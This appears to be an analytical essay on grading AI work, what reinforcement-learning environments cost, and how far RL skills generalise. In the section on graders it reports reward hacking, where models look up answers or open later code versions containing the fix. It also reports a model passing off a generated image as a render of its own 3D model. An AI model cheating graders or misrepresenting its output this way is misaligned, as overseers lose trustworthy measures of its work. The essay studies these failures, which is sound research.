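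Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or did not fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic grader more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers approved hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional solutions were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed old bugs without their usual automatic checks. Much stronger coding models have since appeared, and the gap may be smaller for them.

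In METR's data, maintainers' approval rose from the oldest models to the newest. It rose by about 10 points a year less than the automatic score, though METR considers the evidence for that difference weak. The data therefore don't support Reed's use of the finding as a sign that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising the rate at which maintainers accept the code. There is much stronger evidence of a large gap between the automatic score and the approval rate at any one time.

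Automatic graders can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. When METR had maintainers review a small set of rejected solutions, they found that the grader had wrongly failed a valid one for only 1 of 27 bugs. In this sample, at least, unjustified passes were the bigger problem.

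The Center for AI Safety found a similar gap in the Remote Labor Index with newer models. It built an AI judge to replace its human judges and adjusted it so that its combined score for four earlier models matched the human score of 3.3%. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges had accepted 6.3% and 8.3% of their work. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its own crude 3D model, which a judge can detect only by opening the 3D file.

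The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as human graders did (rank correlation 0.90), which is good enough for choosing between two models. But validation requires knowing how well a model actually performs, and a judge that matched people on one generation of models was wrong by a factor of two or three on the next. Until AI judges improve, developers will need some fresh human judgments of real work for each new generation, however good their learning algorithm is.

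APEX-Agents seems less exposed to this problem because its checklists mostly consist of specific facts. Vidgen and colleagues found that their AI grader agreed with experts on 98.5% of the items, but this doesn't show that they would agree on whether the work is good enough. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists and gave them up because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard.

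### Trying the models in an actual workplace

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. The share of tasks a model completes can be lower than the share of criteria it meets. On APEX-Agents, for example, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on the average task but completed 24.0% of the tasks.

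The following month Epoch tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general AI capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, but its staff know what the work is for, which outside graders usually don't. The result suggests that the highest scores for general capability do not yet guarantee satisfactory work in a particular office.

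Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to be more useful in practice, but mostly for help with separate tasks. A worker whose AI does well on these tests would spend less time producing documents and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results. This seems a fair reading, because in these tests somebody else has already worked out what needs doing.

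### Uneven success within one profession

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

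Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Someone who tested the agents only on monitoring, and assumed they would do as well at writing this code, would have overestimated their success rate by a factor of three.

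The average is no more reliable, because it depends on the mix of tasks. If four fifths of a sample were monitoring tasks and the rest were serving code, the agents would score 68%. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would score 36%. A company whose researchers mostly write serving code would learn little from the 68% figure, even if it came from thousands of tasks.

These figures also give a rough idea of ρ, the correlation between results on two tasks of the same kind. In a sample split equally between the two kinds, success rates of 79% and 25% imply a ρ of about 0.29. That is probably near the upper end for this kind of work, since those are the highest and lowest rates OpenAI reported. The job-by-job scores in APEX-Agents imply a much lower ρ, at most about 0.03 for each of the eight models. But the professionals who wrote those tasks tested them on leading models and adjusted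 them to be hard, which may have reduced the differences in scores between jobs.

OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents, and OpenAI cautions that these choices may have changed between March and October. The figures understate the gain in ability if researchers began to trust the agents with harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that the agents usually fail.

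The length of a task doesn't reliably predict whether AI can do it. At OpenAI, longer research tasks have lower success rates, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project took a person. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly. So a developer can't assume that a model that handles 20-hour projects will manage two-hour ones.

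### Separate skills, or skills that improve together

These uneven results may mean that each kind of work needs its own test. Reed's argument about practice supports this view, with the card game Dominion as one example. The internet is full of strategy advice for Dominion, so Claude writes well about the game, but it isn't great at playing it. A test of its advice would be a poor measure of how well it plays. If the same is true of most jobs, success in 44 occupations gives little reason to expect success in the other 787.

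Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, describes a Mercor project in which a hundred people looked for tasks that an AI agent would get wrong. At first they all found such tasks easily, but six months later only 20 of them could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could find failures again. The agent's improvement on the original tasks had not been enough to prevent failures on the harder ones. Foody runs Mercor, which sells this kind of human expertise, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

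Uneven scores alone don't prove that models lack the relevant data, because some tasks are harder than others. Most people would also find it easier to monitor a training run than to write the software that serves a model to millions of users. And OpenAI has a great deal of its own serving code, so the agents' low success rate on serving tasks may be due more to the difficulty of the work than to missing data.

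On the other reading, different skills are improving together, so progress on a sample of jobs is some evidence of progress on the rest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI's ability jumps suddenly on narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that ability mostly rises gradually across many tasks at once. But they only included text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding doesn't extend to the work that the other tests also omit.

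Failures in very different jobs can also have a common cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed at architecture, game development and web development because they couldn't check their own visual work. Patwardhan and colleagues saw something similar in GDPval, where over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. They added a general instruction, with no data about any occupation, to check the work carefully, including by viewing it as an image. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five points.

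If many failures are like this, testers might do better to sample underlying skills, such as inspecting a drawing or noticing that a file is out of date, than to work through a list of job titles. But a model would still need job-specific knowledge, such as a price list, to price medical equipment correctly, however carefully it checked its work.

Correlations between scores on different tests depend a lot on which models are compared. Across all eight models in Vidgen and colleagues' results, those that did well in one of the three jobs tended to do well in the others, with correlations between pairs of jobs ranging from 0.79 to 0.90. Two weak open models account for most of this. Without them, the correlation between investment banking and corporate law drops to about 0.01, although the other two pairs remain positive, at 0.65 and 0.31. For example, GPT-5 tied for first in banking but came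 last of the remaining six in law.

Six models are far too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast shows how a high correlation can come mainly from the difference between good and poor models. Such a correlation helps little in predicting how one of the best models will do in a new job. A correlation also describes the order of the models, not their level of performance. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents (30%) and the Remote Labor Index (4%).

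Both sides would expect broad gains, because developers have been buying training data for many kinds of work at once. To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to compare occupations for which a developer bought data with similar ones for which it did not. If skills improve together, scores in the second group should rise nearly as fast as in the first. Developers could run this comparison now, since they know what they bought.

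## Covering the economy with reinforcement-learning environments

If skill at one kind of work does little for another, developers have an obvious, laborious remedy, which is to build RL environments for nearly all of them. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI becomes good at what it practises.
2. Most kinds of work are absent from present training data, so AI has had no chance to practise them.
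3. Developers must therefore build environments for most kinds of work.

Reed argues for both premises but draws a different conclusion. He doubts that anyone can build a faithful environment for most jobs without first using AI in them. The original conclusion is closer to the view of people who sell training data. Foody, for instance, contrasts filing tax returns, which people and businesses pay for millions of times over, with teaching an AI to file them, which is a one-time fixed cost.

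### Whether AI is good only at what it practises

Reed's main evidence for the first premise is that AI's abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lost consistently at tic-tac-toe. He thinks this unevenness mostly reflects what the training data happens to contain. He also quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says larger models used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas developers now have to work to develop each one.

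Reed's most concrete example is Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI companies. He says each environment takes one engineer a week and addresses one failure observed in a leading model. He asks whether developers expect to keep solving week-long problems all the way to superintelligence.

Mechanize describes its work differently. It spends the week on a single task and bundles tasks into environments. Each task has to expose a real gap in a leading model's abilities, but ideally it is difficult for several reasons. For example, a task might require the model to question a simulated colleague at length to trace a subtle display bug. Some of the failures Mechanize looks for are also general habits, such as settling an ambiguous design decision without asking anyone or ignoring the conventions of an existing codebase, so a model that lost those habits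 would improve at many other tasks too.

A week of labour is also little evidence of how well the resulting skill transfers to other tasks. It does show that customers still find hand-made tasks worth buying, which would be odd if a model could learn everything from a few hundred of them. This gives Reed some support, but much less than he thinks.

Reed concedes that RL may generalise better than he suggests, but argues that AI companies have been scaling it up for well over a year and would have shown this by now if it did. However, companies publish little about how each batch of training data affected a model, so the lack of published evidence is only weak support for his view.

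The premise also depends on what counts as practice. If debugging a payroll program is practice for debugging an insurance program, developers need far fewer environments than if each program requires a separate skill. Practice transferred only partly for Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet model, since training on forum questions helped it with beginner-level finance but not with real estate.

### Why so much work is missing from the data

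Pretraining text contains plenty of writing about most jobs, but Reed argues that it lacks a record of people doing them. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. Start-up founders have written a lot of advice about raising money, but there is no public archive of funding rounds comparable to GitHub's archive of code. Reed compares learning from such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

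To gauge how much this matters, he imagines that the internet had never existed, so developers had today's talent and computing power but none of the code on it. He guesses that progress in AI coding would then have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now. At $50 an hour, ten billion hours of labour for one field would cost $500 billion.

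Reed admits he is partly guessing about what the companies lack, but Davidson also expects them to lack data on most jobs.

### Mechanize's estimate of 6,000 years

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for Mechanize, gives the most explicit estimate of how much practice RL could use. It starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needed five minutes for each problem, solving them all would take 3 million minutes, or 50,000 hours, which is about 5.7 years without a break.

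R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. Barnett and colleagues estimated that pretraining a leading model then took about 6 × 10²⁶, and considered what would happen if developers used as much computation for RL. A thousand times the computation, used in the same way, requires a thousand times the practice, or roughly 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. These are years of non-stop effort, so 6,000 of them equal about 26,000 working years of 2,000 hours.

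"Used in the same way" means that developers make as many rollouts of each task as DeepSeek did and go through the whole set as many times, which is a large assumption. With ten times as many rollouts per task, developers would need only a tenth of the tasks for the same computing budget. Barnett and colleagues say there is little data on whether these numbers will rise or fall.

The estimate is the amount of practice that a certain computing budget could use up. It isn't based on occupations, so it doesn't show how much practice would cover the economy. Divided equally among the 900 or so occupations in O*NET, 6,000 years would give each one about 58,000 hours, or 29 working years. That is far more than a person needs to learn most jobs, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for today's models, which learn much less from each hour than a person does.

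Barnett and colleagues instead expected much of the practice to come from software, through a method they call *replication training*. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Its program can be compared with the original, so nobody has to judge how good the result is. Simple targets include command-line tools that encrypt files, and later ones could include websites, professional software and games. The method rewards careful reading and recovery from mistakes over long projects. But good tests would still take a lot of engineering, and programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly.

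Barnett and colleagues predict that RL across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They expect an effect similar to the one seen with OpenAI's GPT-3. Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a separate language model to each task. GPT-3 had learned from such a large mixture of text that it could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples.

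On this point Mechanize is closer to Davidson than to Reed, who cites the company's working methods as evidence but says he is unconvinced by its hopes for generalisation. Even Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training would automate all work, because an AI that codes very well could still be a poor manager. They also have a commercial interest in a high estimate of demand, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply to build environments.

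Six thousand years is about 53 million hours. Reed's guess for coding alone starts at 10 billion hours, nearly 200 times as much. The first figure is the time a person would take to do the tasks, while the second is the labour needed to replace what the internet provided. A single number for the data that general AI needs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it resembles.

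### What the tasks would cost

Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI's newsletter put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Applied to 6,000 years of practice, those prices give very different totals depending on how long each task would take a person:

| Human time per task | Number of tasks | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 600 million | $120 billion | $1.2 trillion |
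| 1 hour | 53 million | $11 billion | $105 billion |
| 8 hours | 6.6 million | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |

The totals vary so much because the calculation applies the same price to tasks of any length. Nobody would pay $200 for each of 600 million short mathematics problems, but an eight-hour task could easily cost more than $2,000. Interviewees mentioned $20,000 as a rare price for especially complex software tasks, and 6.6 million tasks at that price would cost $131 billion.

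Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineer* lists a base salary of $350,000, or about $6,700 a week. A task that takes an engineer a week therefore costs more than three times the top of the usual price range in salary alone. At $6,700 each, 6.6 million tasks would cost $44 billion.

These sums also leave out the environments. Barber and Denain report about $20,000 for a copy of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Ten of the $300,000 copies for each of 900 occupations would add $2.7 billion, or less if occupations shared them. A company that wants exclusive use of an environment pays four to five times as much. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. One researcher suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so a much better model would need a new, harder set.

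Estimates of what AI companies now spend on data are rough. In *State of Data*, a talk to AI engineers, Cai (2026) estimated that each leading company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year, but did not establish what that includes. For environments alone, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. If all of it went on tasks, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes figure that the six largest Chinese AI companies together spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. It found no separate estimate for environments.

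Spending on computing power is much larger and easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models this year and about $65 billion next year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It plans to spend as much as $567 billion over the longer term, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

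Spending $13 billion on tasks would be a large but ordinary expense compared with these budgets. OpenAI would have to increase its combined spending on computing and data by roughly 70% to pay $44 billion, and $1.2 trillion is unaffordable.

Mechanize's founders think companies should pay more for each task (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu 2025, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*). They assume that a rollout will soon produce 500,000 tokens, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million. With 64 rollouts per training run, the computing for one task would cost $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. A developer that saved a few hundred dollars on a task would therefore lose more than it saved if the task was bad and wasted that computing.

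In August 2025 they predicted prices of a few thousand dollars within about a year. Barber and Denain found a range mostly below that. The $15 was also the retail price of xAI's Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues defend using this price by arguing that a company could have sold the same computing to customers, but that holds only if customers would have bought it.

These costs are small compared with wages. Spread across 900 occupations, 6.6 million tasks would cost between $1.5 million and $15 million per occupation. Workers in the 831 occupations from which OpenAI drew GDPval earn an average of about $13 billion a year per occupation in the United States alone. Even if Mechanize's estimate were a hundred times too low, the tasks for an average occupation would cost at most about an eighth of one year's wages. Foody's fixed cost would be well worth paying if AI could then do the job.

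### What limits production

Building millions of tasks would require a large workforce as well as money. If each task took an engineer a week, 6.6 million tasks would occupy about 137,000 engineers for a year. Mechanize has around 35 staff, not all of them engineers.

Much of the week is spent on the grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) as the most important mark of quality. A model with internet access may look up the answer, and a model working in a code repository may open later versions of the project that already contain the fix. RL then reinforces the cheating because the grader rewarded it. One founder said closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

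Graders can also give low scores to good work. Mechanize describes a task that required the model to push its finished code to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed the code to the main branch there. The grader checked only the original repository, which had not changed, and gave a score of zero. To catch errors like this, engineers have to read many rollouts and work out whether the model or the task was at fault. Each round of checking is slow because a single rollout can run for a long time.

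The software around the task can also cause problems. Latent Space's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes environments that offer actions the model won't have in real use. For example, a model can come to depend on a shortcut button that doesn't exist in the actual product. The article treats a failure rate above 5% in the environment itself as too high. Copies of websites are a common source of such faults. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that building these copies is slow, rote engineering that AI companies largely outsource. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments" made by asking an AI to throw a site together.

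People in the industry disagree about whether experts are scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially difficult, and that the hard part is managing them and checking their work. Buyers have to make sure, for example, that a contractor hasn't asked a language model to write the task. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that expertise is a severe constraint and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The tasks need people who are very good at such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited.

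Both are probably right, but about different kinds of work. A company can find thousands of accountants, but perhaps only a few dozen people who know how to run a particular stage of chip production. Covering the economy would mean moving steadily from jobs like accounting to jobs that few people know how to do.

Commercial incentives also leave small occupations until last. *Auriel's RL Data Pet Peeves Mini-Series* advises builders to consult labour statistics and choose work that people pay for, which is sensible advice for selling environments. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and coding still supply most environments, while office work such as expense reports and customer records is growing quickly. Makers of business software can help by building environments around their own products, but some firms want to keep AI agents out. Amazon blocks most agents from its site and has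 sued Perplexity over one that shops there.

### How much of the building AI does itself

Mechanize's engineers write little code themselves. They spend most of their time directing coding agents, which build features, write tests and analyse other agents' rollouts. The company says it has automated parts of task creation and expects to automate more.

A task still takes about a week to build. Each one has to be too hard for the best current models, so the tasks get harder as AI improves. Mechanize tells new engineers that their first ideas will probably be too easy, and that making them ten times harder is a good start. It expects future tasks to need whole teams. AI may therefore raise the difficulty of what one engineer can build in a week much faster than it raises the number of tasks.

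*Process RL* (2026), a hackathon project, automated more of the process. It generated new environments from records of failures by Laguna, a model from the AI company Poolside, so that a model could practise avoiding them. The program kept only environments that ran, which removes broken software but can't detect a task that doesn't resemble anybody's work.

In his Forethought essay, Davidson expects AI to design environments, tests and scoring guides for itself, and he points out that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. His case is strongest for AI research, where an AI company can watch its models fail at its own work and have its own experts say what went wrong. Nobody at the company can do the same for a model that prepares a hospital's nursing rota. An AI could write the software for a rota environment in an afternoon, but the grader would need to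 reflect what a ward manager knows about which nurses can cover for which others.

Companies whose products people already use can get around this. According to *Feeding the machine*, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has noted that its users produce just the kind of training data that AI companies pay for. This is Reed's route of getting data from deployment, which works only where customers already find the AI useful and agree to share what they do with it.

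### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel is among the backers listed in Mechanize's advertisement, but he has also made the best-known argument that buying environments is a bad sign. He argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, general AI is not near.

Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist will have some other small problem next week. In his view, workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training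 pipeline for every part of their jobs.

The example also shows the flaw in pricing the economy by occupation. A cost of $15 million for an occupation is small only if the same tasks serve most of the people in it. A hundred practice tasks on one laboratory's slides would cost $20,000 even at the lowest usual price, and no other laboratory would share the cost.

One reply is that it is more efficient to teach AI a common skill once. Patel accepts this only for web browsers and other common tools. He says that most jobs also require a great deal of knowledge specific to a company or situation, and that AI has no reliable, efficient way to pick it up. He doesn't measure how much of this knowledge jobs require, but his answer implies that even perfect coverage of common skills would leave AI unable to finish many jobs.

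Another reply is that the skills earn money in the meantime. A commenter on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that OpenAI had hired Wall Street professionals to make products for high-paying customers, and that this had little to do with its route to general AI. The commenter would have been more impressed if OpenAI had bought from a wider range of the economy. The growth in environments for office work since then has partly widened the range, but businesses will pay for office work, so the reason for this growth could also be commercial.

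Patel's essay contains a partial answer. AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn, which he took as evidence that the models lacked the abilities that matter. The gap has since narrowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, Anthropic alone takes in one dollar for every 450 they earn. A company with that income could sensibly pay to teach its models Excel even if it expected the training to be obsolete in three years, so its purchases are weak evidence of when it expects models to learn for themselves.

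Those who expect general AI soon reply that clumsy RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, because millions of copies of it can then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds this "super implausible", because people have struggled with the problem for most of a century and the automated researcher would lack a child's basic learning ability. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so the companies' purchases suggest that they don't believe in the plan either.

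The point about slides is weak, since a rich company can pursue both aims at once. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that automating the company's own research is the core of its business plan. Patel's doubt about the researcher is harder to dismiss. OpenAI estimates that its agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which shows that a model can do a good deal of research without learning as people do. But somebody has already defined those tasks, and inventing a new way to learn is a much bigger task.

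The dilemma also leaves out the middle case, which Patel himself predicts. He expects learning on the job to improve gradually and to reach human level perhaps five to ten years after the end of 2025. Until then, a model would learn something from each workplace, and probably more if it already knew the software.

Another reader suggested that practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn, as Barnett and colleagues hope. This possibility would do the most damage to the argument. The reader proposed testing whether models trained on more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. If they do not, the reader conceded, Patel is right that AI needs a different design.

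## How far skills learned by reinforcement learning generalise

Developers would not need an environment for every job if models carried over what they learned from one kind of work to another. In some 2026 experiments, training in one setting improved a model's work elsewhere, and in others it made the model worse. Much of this variation comes from how similar the tests were to the training.

### Three distances between training and test

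Suppose a model has practised customer support in one online shop's software. Someone could then test it at any of three distances:

- *New tasks in a known environment.* The model handles a refund request it has never seen, in the same shop's software.
- *A new environment of the same kind.* It does customer support for another shop, with different records, tools and rules.
- *A new domain.* It marks students' coursework or manages a company's servers.

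People often use "generalisation" for all three. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as staying within a domain, and points out that much of the reported evidence for generalisation from RL is of this kind.

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define an environment by its rules, meaning which actions are available, what they do, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. Two environments that an agent can't tell apart by acting in them count as one, even if their code differs. A payroll program rewritten in another programming language is therefore the same environment, but a version that starts rejecting negative entries is a new one. Zhang and colleagues argue that more tasks and rollouts only strengthen a model within one set of rules,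 and that agents often fail when the rules change. This is a position paper, so evidence for these claims has to come from other work.

### New tasks in a known environment

Skills learned by RL generalise well to new tasks in the same environment. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights separately in each of four text-based environments. Its success rate on new tasks from the environment it was trained in rose by 20 to 61 percentage points.

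More tasks of the same kind soon stop helping much, though. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming-contest problems. Performance levelled off early with both sets, and the larger one brought little further gain. The researchers think a lack of variety had become the limit. During RL a model's attempts also become more alike, so it explores less, and training on easy problems can reduce the exploration it needs for hard ones.

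The number of tasks can be a misleading measure of how useful a dataset is. A developer who bought 56,000 more problems of the same kind would have more than tripled the dataset but gained almost nothing.

### What extra environments, tasks and rollouts are worth

He and colleagues measured the value of each kind of extra data separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights in four domains: mathematics with a Python tool, bug fixing in code repositories, websites, and apps. The main figures come from the 8-billion-weight model and the mathematics problems.

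The experiments varied one quantity at a time, increasing the number of environments from 8 to 256, the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240, or the number of rollouts per task-environment pair from 1 to 32.

They kept the amount of practice the same as they added environments, so any improvement came from variety. The model always worked through the same 10,240 tasks in 256,000 pairings of task and environment, with eight rollouts of each pairing and 1,000 updates to its weights. It visited each environment 32,000 times when there were 8 environments and 1,000 times when there were 256.

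Success rates are awkward to compare directly because they can't rise above 100%, so He and colleagues converted them into a loss:

L = −ln(p)

Here p is the success rate on test tasks that the model did not train on. A success rate of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, 50% gives 0.69 and 100% gives 0. They then fitted a curve to each set of results:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

D is the quantity they increased, such as the number of environments. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became, and the rest of the loss is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as D grows, and K is a constant. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply D by 2^(1/α).

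| What the developer adds | Exponent α | Increase that halves the reducible loss | Range in the main runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | about 5 times | 8 to 256 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | about 14 times | 320 to 10,240 |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | about 545 times | 1 to 32 |

He and colleagues estimate L∞ at about 0.10. At that value, halving the reducible loss would raise a model's success rate from 31% to 53%, and halving it again would raise it to 69%. The estimate also implies a ceiling of about 90%. If the fit is right, more variety alone would never bring this model to 99%, the success rate that 300 tasks without a failure can support.

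The figure of 545 is a long extrapolation, since even the extended runs stopped at 48 rollouts. The figure implies that repeating familiar tasks is a poor use of computing power. He and colleagues confirmed this on the 14-billion-weight model by using the same amount of computing power in two ways. A run that used it mainly for more environments and tasks reached 51.3%, while one that used nearly all of it for extra rollouts reached 42.9%.

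The exponents had the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain that He and colleagues tried, though they claim only the order, not the exact values. Adding tasks made almost no difference when there were few environments.

A calibration run in the same paper gives reason for caution about the multiples. He and colleagues did it before the main runs to choose the values they would hold fixed. Doubling the environments from 256 to 512 raised success only from 31.2% to 31.5%. With an exponent of 0.41, the doubling should have cut the reducible loss by a quarter and raised success to about 41%. Doubling the tasks or the rollouts from their chosen values added just as little. These findings are hard to reconcile with the fitted curves, so "five times the environments" is not a sound basis for a budget until another group repeats the work.

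### New worlds and new variants

"Environment" means two different things in these results. In the mathematics domain, all 256 environments are variants of one Python tool. One variant remembers variables between calls, another forgets them, and a third cuts off output after 200 characters. The exponent of 0.41 therefore measures how much a model gains from practising with tools that behave differently, and does not directly show how much it would gain from a second workplace.

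The other domains are more useful here because they contain several worlds, meaning separate repositories, apps or websites. He and colleagues varied the number of worlds while keeping the total at 64 environments. The model fixed 18.0% of the test bugs when all 64 environments were variants of one repository, and 26.1% when there were eight variants of each of eight repositories. For apps, the same change raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%.

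Fitting worlds and variants separately gave exponents of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants. To halve the reducible loss, a developer would need about 5 times as many worlds or 12 times as many variants. The exponent for changing only an environment's content, such as its starting data, was 0.07, lower than the exponent for extra rollouts.

The estimate for worlds is based on very few worlds, at most eight in the main comparison and eleven in a separate test with repositories. The gains also shrank quickly. Going from one repository to two added 4.4 points, from two to four added 2.8, and from four to eight added 0.9. The number of variants per repository fell at the same time, which may explain some of the slowdown. He and colleagues don't extend the curve beyond the range they measured.

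Not all of their tests are equally demanding:

- *Software.* The model trained on 11 repositories, and the test used 12 others. This is a new environment of the same kind.
- *Apps.* The harder part of the test has 417 tasks, and each requires at least one app that the model did not train on. The other apps in a task could be familiar.
- *Websites.* The test had new tasks on the same five sites, so it shows much less about unfamiliar sites. Training on more of the five also meant practising on more of the sites in the test.
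- *Mathematics.* The problems were new, but the world was the same Python tool.

None of these tests covers a new domain. For instance, He and colleagues didn't train a model on code repositories and then test it on a shopping site.

The results on worlds support the broad-data view within a single kind of work. If hospitals are like repositories in this respect, a model learning to write nursing rotas would gain more from the systems of eight hospitals than from 64 versions of one hospital's system. But He and colleagues estimate that, for their small models, worlds are a better purchase than extra tasks only if they cost less than about $40 each, which is far below the cost of a good copy of a website.

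### Limits on mixing in synthetic data

He and colleagues also measured how much AI-generated, or synthetic, data they could add before it did harm. They mixed increasing proportions of it into a pool of mathematics data that they call real. The added data helped at first. With synthetic environments, success peaked at about 2.4 for each real one, and at 9.4 to 1 it was 5% below the result with real data alone. The same 5% drop occurred at 3.4 to 1 for tasks and 1.4 to 1 for rollouts.

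He and colleagues explain this by arguing that some kinds of synthetic data are easier to check than others. A synthetic environment is a program, so running it exposes many of its faults. A synthetic task has only its grader as a check. A synthetic rollout comes from the model itself, so training on it reinforces the model's existing mistakes. To test this explanation, they measured how far each kind of synthetic data moved away from the real data as they added more of it. Rollouts moved away fastest and environments slowest, which fits the explanation.

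The ratios show how far a developer can dilute a pool that already works, in a subject where a computer can check nearly everything. They don't show how many records of actual work a simulated economy would need, so they don't justify simulating nine workplaces for each real one. The "real" data was the pool the researchers started from, and the mathematics problems in it were themselves synthetic. A generator had also produced the variants of the Python tool.

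### Learning one domain can damage another

Liu and colleagues tested generalisation between the least similar tasks. They trained the model in one of four text-based environments and then tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a set of household chores; SciWorld, a simulated laboratory; and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets without getting them stuck.

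In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model got worse in environments it had not practised in. For example, training on household chores cut its success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. The model improved slightly in the other two comparisons, both in Sokoban.

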